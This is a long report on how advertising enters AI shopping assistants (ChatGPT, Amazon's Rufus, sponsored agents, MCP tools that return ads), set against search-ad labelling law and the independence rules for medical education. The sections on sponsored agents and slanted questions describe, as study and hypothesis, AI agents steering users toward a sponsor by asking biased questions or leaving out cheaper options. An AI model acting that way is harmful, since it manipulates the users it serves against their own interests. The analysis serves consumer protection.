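OpenAI soon scaled the feature back. In March 2026, OpenAI said in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* that the first version had not been flexible enough and that shops could now use their own checkouts. Customers of shops on Shopify, a platform for online stores, now pay on the shop's own site, according to OpenAI's *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT*. Walmart has an app inside ChatGPT with its own loyalty scheme and payments. The ChatGPT Wallet announced in November brings some payments back under OpenAI's control, so the question of fees remains.

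OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* contains the current terms, which state that product results are "not ads, nor influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". This is broader than the promise about ads, and presumably rules out favouring a shop because it pays a commission. But the page does not mention commissions, so users cannot learn from it whether OpenAI earns anything from a purchase.

ChatGPT chooses products based on the user's request, any saved preferences, and prices, descriptions and other data from shops and outside providers. It also uses the answer the model drafted before searching. Once the user selects a product, ChatGPT ranks the shops that sell it by factors such as availability, price, quality and whether the shop is the maker or main seller. The price first shown usually comes from the top-ranked shop and may not be the lowest, although ChatGPT may mark the cheapest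 offer it has data on as "Best price".

Shops can also send OpenAI their product data and promotions directly. Target, Sephora and Best Buy were among the first large retailers to do so, and Shopify supplies data for its merchants automatically. OpenAI says this lets a shop's catalogue be "fully represented" in ChatGPT. A shop with a complete and current feed may therefore appear more often than an equally good shop without one, even if OpenAI doesn't favour its partners in the ranking. Perplexity's free merchant programme raised the same problem.

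A shop could measure the advantage of supplying its product feed to ChatGPT. It could supply the feed in some weeks and withdraw it in others, keep its prices and website the same, and count how often ChatGPT recommended its products. This test would not measure the effect of a commission, which only OpenAI can switch off.

### Amazon's sponsored questions

Amazon runs the shop, the assistant and the advertising business. It called the assistant Rufus in its March 2026 announcement to advertisers, while its advertising site now refers to Alexa for Shopping. According to The Keyword, a trade publication, Amazon claimed in a sales presentation obtained by Adweek that Rufus had 250 million active users, who were 60 per cent more likely to complete a purchase than other shoppers. Rufus may not have caused that difference, since people who consult a shopping assistant may already be closer to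 buying.

Amazon automatically makes advertisers' existing sponsored campaigns eligible to appear in its assistant. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI personal shopper is sharing ads with its advice* quotes an earlier notice to advertisers, which said that Rufus "may generate accompanying text based on the context of the conversation". The assistant can therefore write some of the advertising text, whereas OpenAI keeps its chat model separate from the ads below ChatGPT's answers.

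Amazon also sells sponsored prompts, which appear in search results and on product pages and may open a conversation with Rufus when clicked. Amazon's *Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts* (2026) announced that these prompts would become generally available in the United States on 25 March. *Explained*, by the software vendor Intentwise, gives the example "Why choose Product Y as my coffee machine?" According to Intentwise, Rufus writes the prompt and the reply using the product page, the brand's store on Amazon and the campaign's keywords.

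Even an accurate reply to that question would help the sponsor, because it would list reasons to buy Product Y without having to mention a better machine. Amazon tells advertisers that nearly 20 per cent of shoppers who interact with a prompt continue the conversation about that brand, and that adding prompts to one type of ad raises conversions by 6 per cent. The format is openly sponsored, but a label on the prompt would give shoppers limited protection if the conversation that followed looked like ordinary advice.

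Payment may also influence an assistant by changing the order in which a marketplace lists its products. In the e-book experiment, people were only slightly more likely to choose a sponsored book when it came first. Models may be more sensitive to order. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of a product list 77 per cent of the time.

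Affonso built a simulated market with six sellers, a marketplace and a shopping agent that favoured products near the top. The marketplace learned how much weight to give sellers' bids in its ranking, and the sellers learned how much to bid and how hard to promote their products. The study measured consumer surplus, defined as the quality of the chosen product minus its price:

| Who adapts to make more money | Average consumer surplus | Change |
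|---|---|---|
| Nobody; products ranked by quality | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Marketplace only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Sellers' promotion helped buyers when the ranking followed quality, because better sellers had higher margins and could spend more on promotion. When the marketplace sold the top positions, worse sellers could buy them, and the agent was more likely to choose those sellers because it favoured the top of the ranking. The simulation used a formula with this bias built in instead of a real model, so its percentages are not forecasts for Amazon. The results suggest that an agent can pass on the bias in a paid ranking even without instructions to favour a sponsor.

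### Agents that represent an advertiser

OpenAI's Sponsored Agents, which users can chat with after clicking an ad, make it clearer whose interests they serve. OpenAI announced them on 16 September 2026 in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. It first tested them with selected American advertisers, and in late October its *Support & Resources* index still listed the format with guidance on early access.

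The entrepreneur Juozas Kaziukėnas had found the setup screens in July, and Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Business Agent Conversation Campaign Type* (2026) quotes his description. OpenAI first reads the company's website and builds a profile of the business, including common customer questions. The advertiser then writes instructions for the agent and can give it product feeds and live business data. The advertiser can also add forms that collect customers' details. MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* describes these forms as a way to capture sales leads.

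The advertiser pays OpenAI for the ad and is also the operator, since it writes the agent's instructions. If Airline S sponsored an agent and a traveller asked it for a flight to Mumbai, the agent would presumably recommend the $1,300 ticket and leave out the $600 one, as a salesperson at the airline's desk would. A paired test would reveal little because the product is meant to favour the sponsor.

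The user therefore needs to know that the adviser has changed. OpenAI labels the conversation, keeps it separate from the original chat, and calls it "distinct from ChatGPT's independent answers" (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*). But the agent appears inside ChatGPT, and some users may trust it as much as ChatGPT's ordinary answers. More than half of the people in the labelled e-book group still chose a sponsored book, so a label may not be enough to make users wary.

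The privacy terms change at the same point. Advertisers normally receive only totals such as views and clicks, but OpenAI says that an advertiser can see the messages a user sends it through an ad. If a traveller tells Airline S's agent that the trip is for a funeral, the airline can infer that they can't easily postpone it.

If a user has turned on the chat-history setting and asks ChatGPT itself about an ad, ChatGPT can refer to that conversation in later chats. If it treated conversations with Sponsored Agents the same way, the airline's sales pitch could influence a later, unlabeled answer.

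### Influence through an agent's questions

An agent that asks what the user wants can influence the recommendation before it compares any products. Amazon's sponsored prompts do this openly by giving the shopper a question about the sponsor's product. The slanted questions in Li's shopping test did this less visibly, covering the sponsor's strength but not its rival's.

One of Li's examples shows why the conversation itself may not reveal the problem. Suppose two pairs of headphones have these ratings out of ten:

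| | Sound | Comfort | Battery life | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 103 |
| Pair B (sponsored) | 4 | 10 | 6 | 114 |

Each simulated shopper has fixed weights for the three features, which add up to one. A product's value to the shopper is:

value = sum of (weight × rating ÷ 10) − (price − lowest price) ÷ 400

The first shopper cares mainly about sound, with weights of 0.68 for sound, 0.22 for comfort and 0.10 for battery life. Pair A is worth 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.760 to this shopper, and pair B is worth 0.525. For the second shopper, the weights for sound and comfort are swapped, so pair A is worth 0.530 and pair B is worth 0.801.

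The agent asks both shoppers whether comfort or battery life matters more. Both truthfully answer comfort, and the agent recommends pair B to both, which is right for the second shopper but wrong for the first. An auditor could not tell from the conversations which shopper had lost out, because they are identical and neither shopper had a chance to mention sound.

Li repeated the test using a simple statistical rule instead of the language model to choose the product, and the slanted questions had almost the same effect. A second language model made the same choice as the first in all 120 cases it received. The problem was therefore the missing information, and using a better model to choose the product would probably not have fixed it.

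The slanted question reduced the shoppers' average value by 0.055 across all 40 cases. All of the loss came from the 24 cases where the sponsored product was not the best choice, and the average loss in those cases was 0.091. Adding a neutral question whenever the first answer left too much doubt nearly eliminated the loss, but it worked no better than asking the neutral question from the start.

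Li acknowledges that the shoppers were simulated, that the researcher invented their preferences, and that the agent asked harmful questions only when explicitly instructed to. Under the milder prompt, its questions covered both important features in 39 of 40 cases. The test shows that slanted questions can work, but it is not evidence that Amazon or OpenAI uses them.

An auditor who suspected slanted questions could compare what the agent asks with and without a sponsor. In the headphone example, the comparison would show whether the sponsored agent asked about sound less often, even if no single conversation looked wrong.

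### Tools that return ads

Assistants also get information from outside tools, and the tools' owners may earn money from the results. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting such tools to models. A program called a server lists its tools and the inputs each one needs. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, and the result is added to the text the model reads.

*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, November 2026) is a census of MCP servers that return ads. The researchers first identified 173 advertising networks that serve agents or chat apps. They then gathered server addresses from those networks, software registries, security-certificate records, tool directories and settings files on GitHub. Of the 332,130 addresses they contacted, 101,363 responded and listed what they offered without requiring a login.

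The researchers had a language model write test queries and sent them only to tools that appeared to read data without changing anything. They did not open any ad links, because a click could have cost an advertiser money. Other language models then checked the suspicious results against a written definition that counted a result as an ad only if there was evidence of a paid relationship.

The researchers found evidence of ads on 579 servers, or 0.57 per cent of those that responded. Of these, 495 mentioned sponsored or affiliate content in their descriptions, 226 returned ads during the test, and 142 did both. The researchers also examined the code of 122,656 MCP packages, which users install on their own computers, and found only 52 that served ads.

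Ads were rare, but the percentages count servers, not how much people use them. A popular shopping tool could reach more people than thousands of servers that hardly anyone has installed. Pouryousef and colleagues treat their count as a minimum because their census missed servers behind a login, including 159,724 of the addresses they contacted, and because they sent each tool only a few queries.

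The servers' owners inserted at least 54 per cent of the ads. Advertising networks and other outside sources accounted for 4 per cent, and the researchers could not attribute the rest. Most of the owners' ads were affiliate links, which pay the owner a commission if someone buys. Adding such a link to an unbiased search result need not change the ranking, but it gives the owner a reason to prefer shops that pay. Items that sponsors paid to have inserted can directly change what the model receives, but the researchers identified only 197, on nine servers.

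The ads often changed with the user's request. The researchers measured the overlap between two sets of ads by dividing the number they shared by the number of distinct ads across both, so two sets of four ads with three in common would have an overlap of 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. Repeating a query gave an average overlap of 0.94. Changing the topic reduced it by 0.42, and changing only the purpose of the query, for example by asking to buy something, reduced it by 0.40.

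The disclosures did not change with the request, and most were poor:

| Information supplied with the ad | Share of 6,499 ads |
|---|---|
| Advertiser's name | 30.0% |
| Statement of the commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| Explicit "sponsored" label | 9.3% |
| Separation from ordinary results | 6.5% |
| Reason for showing the ad | 5.5% |

About 42 per cent of the ads came with none of this information. About 65 per cent of the links hid their destination, usually behind a redirect on the server owner's site. EasyList, a list that web browsers use to block ads, recognised only 4.5 per cent of them.

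The model can leave even a clear label out of its answer, so the user may not see it. Pouryousef and colleagues examined only the tool's output, so they do not know how often this happens. Tool owners also have a reason not to label their ads. Earlier experiments found that shopping agents were less likely to choose a product marked "Sponsored", so an owner who discloses a payment could lose sales to one who hides it.

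The researchers propose adding standard fields to MCP results for the label, the advertiser, the commercial relationship, the reason for the ad and the link's destination. The app could display this information beside the item regardless of what the model wrote. This would keep labels from being lost, but it would still depend on owners declaring their payments. An app could catch some omissions by looking for affiliate codes in the links, although redirects would hide many of these codes.

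### What a promise about ads leaves out

OpenAI tells users that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers "have no ability to shape, rank, or alter" its responses. Taken literally, the second statement is too broad, because a retailer that buys ads may also supply a product feed, which is meant to affect answers by giving ChatGPT current products and prices. The statement makes sense only if it refers to the retailer's advertising. OpenAI's shopping terms would then cover the retailer's other dealings, including the feed.

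| Source of influence | Covered by the promise about ads? | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on a purchase | Not clearly | Shopping terms rule out influence from partnerships |
| Shop's product feed | No | Shopping terms rule out favouring partners, but a fuller feed can still help a shop |
| Sponsored Agent | No; OpenAI distinguishes it from ChatGPT's answers | Label and separate conversation |
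| Paid result from an outside tool | Not clearly; the tool's owner receives the money | Depends on the tool's disclosure and whether the model repeats it |

The last row also applies to assistants that refuse ads. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 and lets users connect outside tools to Claude. If one of those tools returns an affiliate link and Claude includes it in an answer, the tool's owner may earn a commission while Anthropic earns nothing. Anthropic has promised that Claude's answers will not contain product placements users did not ask for, but it may have no way of knowing that the link earns a commission.

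## Paid results in search engines and the law on labelling

Search engines had this conflict of interest long before assistants did. Google's founders, Brin and Page (1998), described it while they were doctoral students at Stanford. In an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the paper that presented their prototype, they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

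Brin and Page cited a report that OpenText, an early search engine, sold the top position for particular searches. This caused an uproar, and OpenText did not last as a search engine. But Brin and Page thought the market would tolerate subtler bias, such as adding a little to the scores of "friendly" companies and subtracting a little from competitors' scores. If two pages score 0.80 and 0.78, adding 0.03 to the second reverses their order, and nobody outside the company can see why.

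In another of their examples, the advertiser lost out. A major search engine did not return a large airline's home page for searches of the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad for that search, which a better search engine would have made unnecessary. The maker of an assistant could have a similar reason to leave a company out of its answers until the company bought an ad. A paired test that switched one sponsor's payment on and off might miss this, because the answer above the ad could be equally poor with and without the payment.

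Brin and Page concluded that the world needed a transparent search engine "in the academic realm". Google instead became a company that sold ads. Their evidence was a few anecdotes, which do not show that Google later favoured advertisers in its unpaid results. American regulators took up the narrower question of whether people could tell ads from other results.

### What the FTC asked for in 2002 and 2013

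In 2001 the campaign group Commercial Alert complained about seven search companies to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the American ban on deceptive business practices. FTC staff decided not to recommend action, but wrote to search companies about what they should disclose. In its published reply, the FTC (2002) distinguished between paid placement, where a website pays for a higher position, and paid inclusion, where it pays to be in the index that results are drawn from, or to get in sooner.

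FTC staff wanted search engines to clearly label paid placements as paid. They also wanted them to clearly explain any paid inclusion and how it affected the results, and to avoid statements that might mislead people about how the results were produced. Search engines had historically ranked pages by relevance, so people could reasonably expect an impartial list. The FTC had already applied the same principle to television programmes that were really commercials and to ads that looked like magazine articles.

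Of the 12 search sites run by the seven companies, 11 already separated paid placements from other results, but some used labels such as "Spotlight" or "Resources", or no label. None explained paid inclusion adequately. The staff cited a survey in which 60 per cent of American internet users had not heard that some search engines took fees for prominent listings. Once told, 80 per cent said it was important for search engines to disclose this.

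Perplexity's merchant programme, which gives shops a better chance of being recommended in return for product data, closely resembles paid inclusion. The staff accepted that paid inclusion could benefit users by adding sites, as long as it did not distort the ranking. But their advice concerned payment, and shops join Perplexity's programme for free.

Compliance slipped over the following decade. In Search Engine Land's *A Letter To The FTC Regarding Search Engine Disclosure Compliance*, a journalist who had covered search since 1996 told the FTC that it seemed to be failing to enforce its own guidelines. In June 2013 the FTC announced that paid results had become harder to distinguish from unpaid ones, and its staff sent new letters to seven general search engines, including Google and Bing, and to 17 that specialised in shopping, travel or local business.

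The 2013 letters recommended more prominent shading, a prominent border, or both. They also mentioned voice assistants on phones, and advised that ads should be clearly distinguishable whatever form search takes in future. An AI assistant that answers shopping questions can be seen as one of those forms.

### How Google's labels changed

Google soon did the opposite of what the letters recommended. Search Engine Land's *A visual history of Google ad labeling in search results* records the labelling changes up to January 2020, and later reports cover subsequent changes.

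| Date | How Google marked text ads |
|---|---|
| 2007 | Yellow background, replacing blue |
| 2010 | Violet background, for about a year before yellow returned |
| 2013 | Paler yellow background; by the end of the year, Google was testing a yellow "Ad" label without shading |
| 2014 | Small yellow "Ad" label beside each ad, worldwide |
| 2016 | Green label, the same colour as the web address |
| 2017 | Green letters on white with a thin green outline |
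| 2019 | Black "Ad" with no outline, on phones |
| January 2020 | The same style on desktop computers, followed by a backlash and further experiments |
| Later | Bold black "Sponsored" on a line of its own |
| 2025 | One "Sponsored results" heading for a group of ads |

Other search engines were no more consistent. Search Engine Land's *After FTC Guidelines, Ad Demarcations In Search Engine Results Have Become More Muted* called Yahoo's ad labels on phones "nearly invisible", though Bing used a light green background there.

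In 2016 Google's executive responsible for text ads justified the green label by saying it reduced the number of colours on the page and made information easier to digest. Google justified the 2019 redesign with earlier tests, which found that most users could identify websites more easily. Neither reason concerns whether people could identify the ads. Google also had a financial reason to prefer fainter labels, since advertisers usually pay when someone clicks, but this does not prove that money drove the decision. In its rules for partner sites that show Google ads, Google still suggests background shading to set ads apart.

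The latest design partly reverses the trend. Google says the larger heading stays on screen as people scroll, covers no more than four text ads at a time, and has a button that hides them. But PPC Land's *Google introduces sticky sponsored results label and hide ads control* points out that the individual ads look much like unpaid results and have no label of their own. Users therefore have to notice where the group ends.

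ChatGPT's ads started with stronger markings than Google's have now. Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* notes that ChatGPT's ads have a grey background as well as a "Sponsored" label, but is unimpressed that OpenAI calls this "visually separated". OpenAI's promise of a clear label does not commit it to keeping the grey background.

### Whether people recognise search ads

The most thorough test of whether people recognise search ads took place in December 2013, when Google was abandoning the shaded background behind its ads. For *An Empirical Investigation on Search Engine Ad Disclosure* (2017), Lewandowski, Kerkmann and colleagues showed a representative sample of 1,000 German internet users five screenshots of Google results and asked them to mark either all the ads or all the unpaid results on each one.

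| Results page | What participants had to mark | Entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred page showing only the layout | Ads | 25.8% |
| Taxes | Ads | 35.0% |
| Buying glasses | Unpaid results | 19.0% |
| Vivienne Westwood, the fashion designer | Ads | 15.8% |
| Buying a laptop | Unpaid results | 7.6% |

Only 1.3 per cent got all five right. That figure exaggerates the problem because overlooking a single ad counted as a failure. Another 9.6 per cent made no wrong identifications but missed something. The laptop page also contained a box of Google Shopping results, which were unpaid at the time and which most participants did not mark. The share of people who mistook at least one ad for an unpaid result is a better guide to the potential harm. It was 27.6 per cent for glasses and 29.4 per cent for laptops.

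About nine in ten participants gave their general search skills one of the top two grades, but overall, those who graded themselves higher were not significantly better at telling ads from results.

The survey also included a randomised experiment, reported separately in *Are Ads on Google Search Engine Results Pages Labeled Clearly Enough?* (Lewandowski, Sünkler and Kerkmann, 2017). Participants imagined entering a cooking competition and looked at a results page for "calamari recipe". Half saw the first two results with yellow shading and an ad marking, while the others saw the same page without the shading or marking. All the results were actually unpaid.

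| Participants | Chose the first result, unmarked | Chose it, marked as an ad | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified ads consistently in the other tasks | 64.4% | 21.6% | 42.8 points |
| Did not | 58.0% | 40.3% | 17.7 points |
| Everyone | 58.6% | 38.4% | 20.2 points |

The marking made people much less likely to choose the first result, which shows that a visible label can change behaviour. The effect was more than twice as large among people who could identify ads consistently, but that group had only 96 people across both versions. They may also have differed from the rest in other ways, although the two groups made similar choices when nothing was marked.

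Nobody in the experiment lost money, and participants marked a screenshot instead of clicking real links. Some also passed over a good recipe because of the label. The result looks more encouraging than those of the e-book experiments, perhaps because a search listing promotes a page in a line or two, whereas the chatbot argued for the sponsored book.

Many people still fail to recognise paid search results under newer labels. *Adults Media Use and Attitudes Report 2025* (2025), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, found that 51 per cent of search engine users identified sponsored links. The figure was 59 per cent for people over 65 and only 37 per cent for those aged 16 to 24, so growing up with search engines does not seem to help. In the following year's survey, reported by the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next, 81 per cent of people said they could recognise advertising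 but only 52 per cent correctly identified paid search results. These tests differ from the German one, so comparing the results cannot establish whether recognition has improved since 2013.

### Ads around Google's and Microsoft's generated answers

Google has extended its search ads to AI Overviews instead of creating a separate auction. According to the official documentation that Qiu and Mei reviewed in May 2026, ads from ordinary search, shopping and app campaigns can appear above, below or, in some countries, within an overview. Advertisers cannot bid separately for these places. The "Sponsored results" heading appears above or below the overview. Ji and colleagues note that Google matches ads using both the user's query and the text of the generated answer. Information therefore passes from the answer to the advertising system, as it does in ChatGPT.

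Google also said in May 2025 that it was testing ads below and within responses in AI Mode, its conversational form of search. An ad within a response needs a clearer boundary than one in a list of links, because readers expect each link to come from a different website but may read a generated answer as the work of a single author.

Microsoft places ads below Copilot's answer and chooses them using the whole conversation in that session. An introduction, which Microsoft calls an "ad voice", explains how each ad relates to the conversation. This could help users see why an ad has appeared, but it also makes Copilot appear to be presenting the ad. An introduction that said the product suited the user would be close to a recommendation.

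The two companies' statements, as Qiu and Mei record them, mainly explain where ads appear and how the systems select them, and include no promise like OpenAI's that ads do not influence the answers. Google does tell website owners that it accepts no payment to rank a site higher in ordinary search. That policy should protect the ranking of pages an overview might draw on, but it does not cover how the model chooses among those pages or describes the products.

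### American and European law

Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices, applies to companies that offer AI assistants as it does to any other business. The FTC considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to their detriment. If Airline S secretly paid for a recommendation and a traveller booked the $1,300 flight because the advice looked impartial, the FTC would have a strong case.

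The search letters are weaker than a law because they set out the staff's view of how to avoid deceiving people. The 2002 reply expressly left open whether the companies had broken the law. Google's fading labels show that such advice may achieve little without enforcement.

European Union law is more specific about paid rankings. Since a 2019 amendment, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned traders from answering a consumer's search query without clearly disclosing ads and any payment made specifically for a higher ranking. It defines ranking as the relative prominence given to products, whatever technology is used to present them. Asking an assistant for a flight could plausibly count as a search query, and naming Airline S first could count as ranking it, though the legislators did not have chat assistants in mind.

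The amendment's preamble says an indirect payment can also count, such as a higher commission a seller accepts in return for a better position. But a general listing fee does not count unless it is meant to secure a higher ranking. The rule therefore fits a special commission from Airline S better than a flat 2 per cent fee from every shop, even though the flat fee also rewards recommending more expensive products.

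Two other EU laws deal with the identification of ads:

- **The E-Commerce Directive** requires online services to make commercial messages, and the businesses behind them, clearly identifiable.
- **The Digital Services Act** requires online platforms to tell users that something is an ad, on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it and the main criteria used to target it. But the Act defines a platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, which does not obviously describe a private conversation with an assistant.

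### Senator Markey's proposals

Ji and colleagues report that in 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven large AI companies about the safeguards on advertising in their assistants. They also report that he introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, a bill to stop chatbots from showing ads to minors. In October they still described the bill as a proposal.

Questions from a single senator put public pressure on companies but do not create a legal duty. The bill would legally require the whole industry to follow a rule that OpenAI adopted for its advertising test, which is not to advertise to minors. Other companies would then share OpenAI's problem of knowing which users are minors. Adults would still have to rely on the general law on deception.

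### Labels without independence

Labelling rules require companies to identify paid material, but they generally do not require the rest of the answer to be independent. In their 2002 reply, for example, FTC staff considered a search engine in which every listed site has paid to be included, making it "essentially an advertising medium". They did not object to such a business and said only that it should disclose this adequately.

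The 2013 cover letter to specialised search engines (Engle, 2013) gives companies a similar choice. They should either distinguish ads from natural results or make clear that the results are "based at least in part on payment by a third party". A travel assistant could therefore probably satisfy this guidance with a clear, prominent notice above its recommendations saying that commissions affect their order, even if it never showed the $600 flight to Mumbai.

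The EU's ban on undisclosed paid rankings has the same limit, because a company can comply by disclosing the payment. The Digital Markets Act goes further by forbidding large companies designated as gatekeepers from ranking their own products above similar ones from rivals, and by requiring them to rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory terms. These rules cover unpaid results, but they apply only to services that the European Commission has designated, and they mainly target companies that favour their own products rather than those that take money from an outside business such as an airline.

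American law gives some force to a voluntary promise of independence. If OpenAI let payments influence ChatGPT's answers while telling users that they did not, the promise could be deceptive, however carefully OpenAI labelled its ads. The FTC could demand internal records to find out, which users and outside researchers cannot do. A company that makes no such promise gives the FTC less to enforce, so the law may discourage companies from making the commitment users would find most useful.

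## The independence rules for doctors' continuing education

A search company can usually satisfy the labelling rules by disclosing a payment, even if the payment changes its results. American medicine has a stricter rule for continuing medical education (CME), the courses that qualified doctors take to stay current. A drug company may help pay for a course, but it may not influence what the course teaches.

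The Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education (ACCME), a private body, writes and enforces this rule. It accredits the organisations that run the courses (called "providers"), such as medical schools, hospitals, doctors' societies and education companies. Doctors often need credits from accredited courses to keep a licence or certificate, so a provider has a lot to lose if ACCME withdraws its accreditation.

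### Why companies paid for courses

Doctors choose which drugs their patients take, so a course that changes what they prescribe can be valuable to a drug maker. Drug makers told the US Senate Finance Committee that their educational grants were part of a broad strategy to sell their products (*New Finance Committee Report Focuses on Drug Company Grants for Medical Education*). In *Commercial Support for Continuing Medical Education* (2003), Kopelow, who then ran the Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education (ACCME), estimated that companies paid about half of the billion dollars spent on continuing medical education each year. He also wrote that virtually every speaker seemed to have some relationship with industry.

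The first detailed rules came when the government was threatening to act. Senator Edward Kennedy had led hearings on marketing in medical education, and in October 1991 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a paper on possible limits. The drug makers' trade association replied that ACCME accreditation was enough to assure independence, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. The American Medical Association had meanwhile set up a task force. One of its leaders recalled the feeling that "we ought to get together and fix this ourselves", according to MM&M's *CME explosion*. ACCME based its 1992 standards on the task force's draft.

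### What each version added

The 1992 standards relied mainly on disclosure. Speakers had to tell learners about their relevant financial ties, and providers had to name any company that supported the course. The standards also covered independence and advertising, but they left learners to judge whether a speaker with a conflict of interest was biased. Kopelow thought this asked too much of people who had come to learn. He had also estimated that about 30 per cent of providers did not disclose every conflict.

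The 2004 standards moved that job to the provider, which had to find out about speakers' ties while planning the course and resolve any conflict before teaching began. They also listed six decisions that a company could not control.

In January 2007, ACCME went further and asked whether companies should fund accredited courses at all, according to Kopelow's (2009) testimony to a Senate committee in *Medical Research and Education*. One proposal was to ban company funding, and another was to pool companies' donations in a new, independent body that would fund providers. ACCME decided in March 2009 not to end company funding. Kopelow said that dismantling the system without an alternative would be the worst outcome.

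From August 2009, ACCME no longer accredited companies that marketed, resold or distributed healthcare products. Some education businesses in the same corporate group as such a company reorganised to put "firewalls" between the two, and asked ACCME whether these were enough.

The current version is ACCME's *Standards for Integrity and Independence in Accredited Continuing Education* (2020), which providers had to follow in full from January 2022. It made several changes:

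- A subsidiary of a company that sells treatments cannot be accredited, whatever firewall separates the two.
- Speakers must report ties from the past 24 months, up from 12, and the provider decides which ones are relevant.
- Speakers may not use a course to sell their own products or services.
- Providers need a learner's consent before giving that person's name or contact details to a company.

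ACCME also relaxed some requirements. Speakers no longer have to report their spouses' ties, and courses on non-clinical subjects such as leadership are exempt from the rules on speakers' ties. The edition of the requirements ACCME (2025) issued in October keeps the 2020 wording.

### Who may run a course and who may shape it

ACCME will not accredit a company whose main business is making, marketing, selling or distributing healthcare products used by or on patients. These "ineligible companies", as ACCME calls them, include drug and device makers and the advertising agencies that work for them. In *Independence from industry cannot be compromised*, McMahon (2017), Kopelow's successor at ACCME, argues that a company's employees must serve its business interests, whereas doctors must put patients first. McMahon thinks the possibility of companies compromising what doctors hear is reason enough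 to keep them out, even though some could teach well.

The test leaves other financial interests alone. An insurer can be accredited, for example, although it may save money if doctors prescribe cheaper drugs.

The six decisions in the 2004 standards cover the whole life of a course:

1. What doctors need to learn
2. The course's objectives
3. Its content and how to present it
4. The people who will control the content
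5. The teaching methods
6. The evaluation

Deciding what doctors need to learn matters as much as choosing the course content. If a company could decide that doctors needed a course on an undertreated condition, it might sell more of its drug even if every slide were accurate.

The 2020 standards shorten the list to planning, choice of speakers, delivery and evaluation, but make the test stricter. The 2004 version required that decisions be made "free of the control" of a company, while the current one rules out "any influence or involvement" by a company's owners or employees.

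Those owners and employees generally cannot plan or teach a course. ACCME makes three exceptions: when the subject has nothing to do with the company's products, when the course covers only basic research or research methods, and when a technician shows doctors how to operate a device. In a 2009 example, company staff ran the equipment in a course on blood-vessel procedures. ACCME allowed this but said the staff must never discuss when to use a device or compare it with a competitor's.

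### How providers handle grants and speakers

ACCME defines commercial support as money or goods that an ineligible company gives towards a course. The company and the provider must sign an agreement on the terms and purpose before the course starts. The money goes to the provider, which decides how to spend it. The provider can use it to pay speakers' fees and travel or to reduce the price for everyone who attends, but not to pay for learners' travel or hotels. The provider must tell learners who supplied the money and keep accounts that ACCME and the company can ask to see.

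A separate process covers speakers' own ties to industry. The provider first collects details of every financial relationship a speaker has had with an ineligible company in the past 24 months, however small. It excludes owners and employees of these companies unless an exception applies. For everyone else, it identifies ties to companies whose products relate to the course. It must then "mitigate" these ties by taking steps to stop them from biasing the content, and record those steps. Before the course begins, it tells learners who has a relevant tie, with which company and of what kind, and states that it has mitigated all of them.

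ACCME largely lets the provider decide how to mitigate financial relationships. A paid consultant to a drug company can therefore teach about its drug after a suitable check, while an employee cannot. Employees are treated differently because they have a legal duty to the company, but a consultant who hopes for more work may feel much the same pressure.

### Keeping marketing away from teaching

The rule about on-screen ads has changed. The 2004 version, as reprinted in ACCME's *Standards for Commercial Support* (2014), barred ads from being "visible on the screen at the same time as the CME content" and from appearing between one screen of a course and the next.

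The 2020 standards drop that wording. Standard 5.2(b), which covers print, online and digital courses, begins: "Learners must not be presented with marketing while engaged in the accredited education activity." It also requires that learners be able to take the course without having to click through, watch or listen to product ads.

The current rule depends on what the learner is doing and no longer mentions screens. An ad beside a lesson would still break it, as would a labelled ad box like the one below ChatGPT's answers. Ads shown just before or after a lesson are harder to judge. At a live course, companies may not market in the teaching space for 30 minutes before or after a session. ACCME sets no such interval online, so a provider could presumably show an ad as soon as the learner finishes.

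Course materials such as slides and handouts may not carry a company's logo or a product's trade name. A notice thanking a company for its support may give only the company's name.

ACCME has extended these rules to courses that use AI. Its *Guidance on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) requires providers to keep advertisers, sponsors and supporters from influencing any AI recommendation engine in an accredited course. In April, its *Urgent Alert on the Use of AI in Accredited CE* (2026) made providers solely responsible for the AI output learners receive, even if an outside vendor built the system. Providers must test the system's answers before release and again when the model or its prompts change. Their contracts must also give them access to records of what the system generated. These requirements do not apply when a doctor consults an ordinary assistant outside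 a course.

### A grant for a diabetes course

Suppose the maker of a new diabetes drug offers a medical school $50,000 towards a one-day course on treating diabetes. That is close to the 2025 average of about $47,700 per commercially supported activity.

| Stage | The company may | The company may not |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Decide whether to support the course | Suggest objectives, topics or speakers |
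| Payment | Give the school $50,000 under a written agreement and ask how it spent the money | Pay the speakers, the caterer or the venue directly |
| Attendance | Help make the course cheaper for every doctor | Pay for doctors' travel, or get their names without their consent |
| Acknowledgement | Have the school name it as a supporter | Have its logo or the drug's trade name on the slides |
| Marketing | Rent a stand in the lobby under a separate arrangement | Make the stand a condition of the grant, or promote the drug in the lecture room within 30 minutes of the teaching |
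| Afterwards | See the accounts | Distribute a recording of the accredited course |

The school wants a speaker who earned consulting fees from the company 18 months ago. The 2004 standards would not have required the speaker to report those fees, but the current standards do. The school must also act on the tie because the course covers the company's drug. It might ask a diabetes specialist with no such ties to check that the slides treat older, cheaper drugs fairly. The school can pay the speaker's fee for the day out of the $50,000, and ACCME does not count this as a financial tie to the company because the school controls the money.

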